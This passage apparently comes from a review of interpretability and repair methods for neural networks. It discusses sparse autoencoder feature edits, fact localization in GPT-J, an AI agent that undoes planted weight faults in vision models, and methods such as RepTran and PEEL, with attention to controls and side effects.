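Editing a single feature can understate its importance, because removing it may change little if other features carry the same evidence. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reducing a "blue feathers" feature did change the answer for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a grey bird, as expected. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had less success with eight hand-picked features of an aircraft classifier. The features helped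 to locate the parts of the picture that mattered, but individual features did not necessarily cause the classifier's answers.

The choice of examples matters too. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) deletes concepts, such as the pink colour of a flower, from a classifier's reasoning to correct its errors. Its illustrations are a random sample of only the errors that the deletion corrected, so they can't show how often a plausible deletion fails.

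### When a repair works without the right diagnosis

Retraining on hidden subclasses can improve a network without showing why it made a particular mistake, and so can more precise repairs. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a language model is the layer where the fact seems to be stored. One editing method scored 99% at layer 6 of GPT-J, but it also scored over 96% at every other layer except the last. A successful edit at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

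In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link between diagnosis and repair. They planted faults in vision models, such as flipped filters or reversed colour channels, and asked an AI agent to find and undo them by editing the weights. The agent repaired the fault in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. But these faults each have a specific inverse, so a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong edit, whereas many different changes could correct a model that misclassifies a cat as a dog.

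A control can help show whether a repair works because the diagnosis was right or for some other reason. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a teacher to decide which edited pictures to use for retraining, and also tests a teacher that decides at random. If the network improved as much with the random teacher, the improvement would be due to the extra pictures rather than the teacher's judgement about the cue.

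A repair should also be judged by the correct answers it breaks. *RepTran* (2026), which presents a method for repairing transformers, counts both the errors repaired and the correct answers broken. It also tested the method without each of the two parts of the score that selects which units to change, and no version both repaired more errors and broke fewer correct answers.

Alavi shows that acting on a correct diagnosis can still cause new errors. Suppose the cat's shape in the earlier example adds only 1 instead of 3. A cat with a collar on a carpet then scores 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the network classifies it correctly. If retraining removes the network's reliance on the background, the score becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies the cat as a dog. The background was a spurious cue, but it had been offsetting the effect of the collar.

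PEEL's results also depend on the quality of the edits. With a library of exact edits for the test collections, it used the network's mistakes to choose the right ones, and on two collections it beat methods that use subclass labels. With edits made by generative software, it improved on ordinary training in five of six collections but did worse than with the exact edits. Such software can alter the animal along with the background, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the network's answer.
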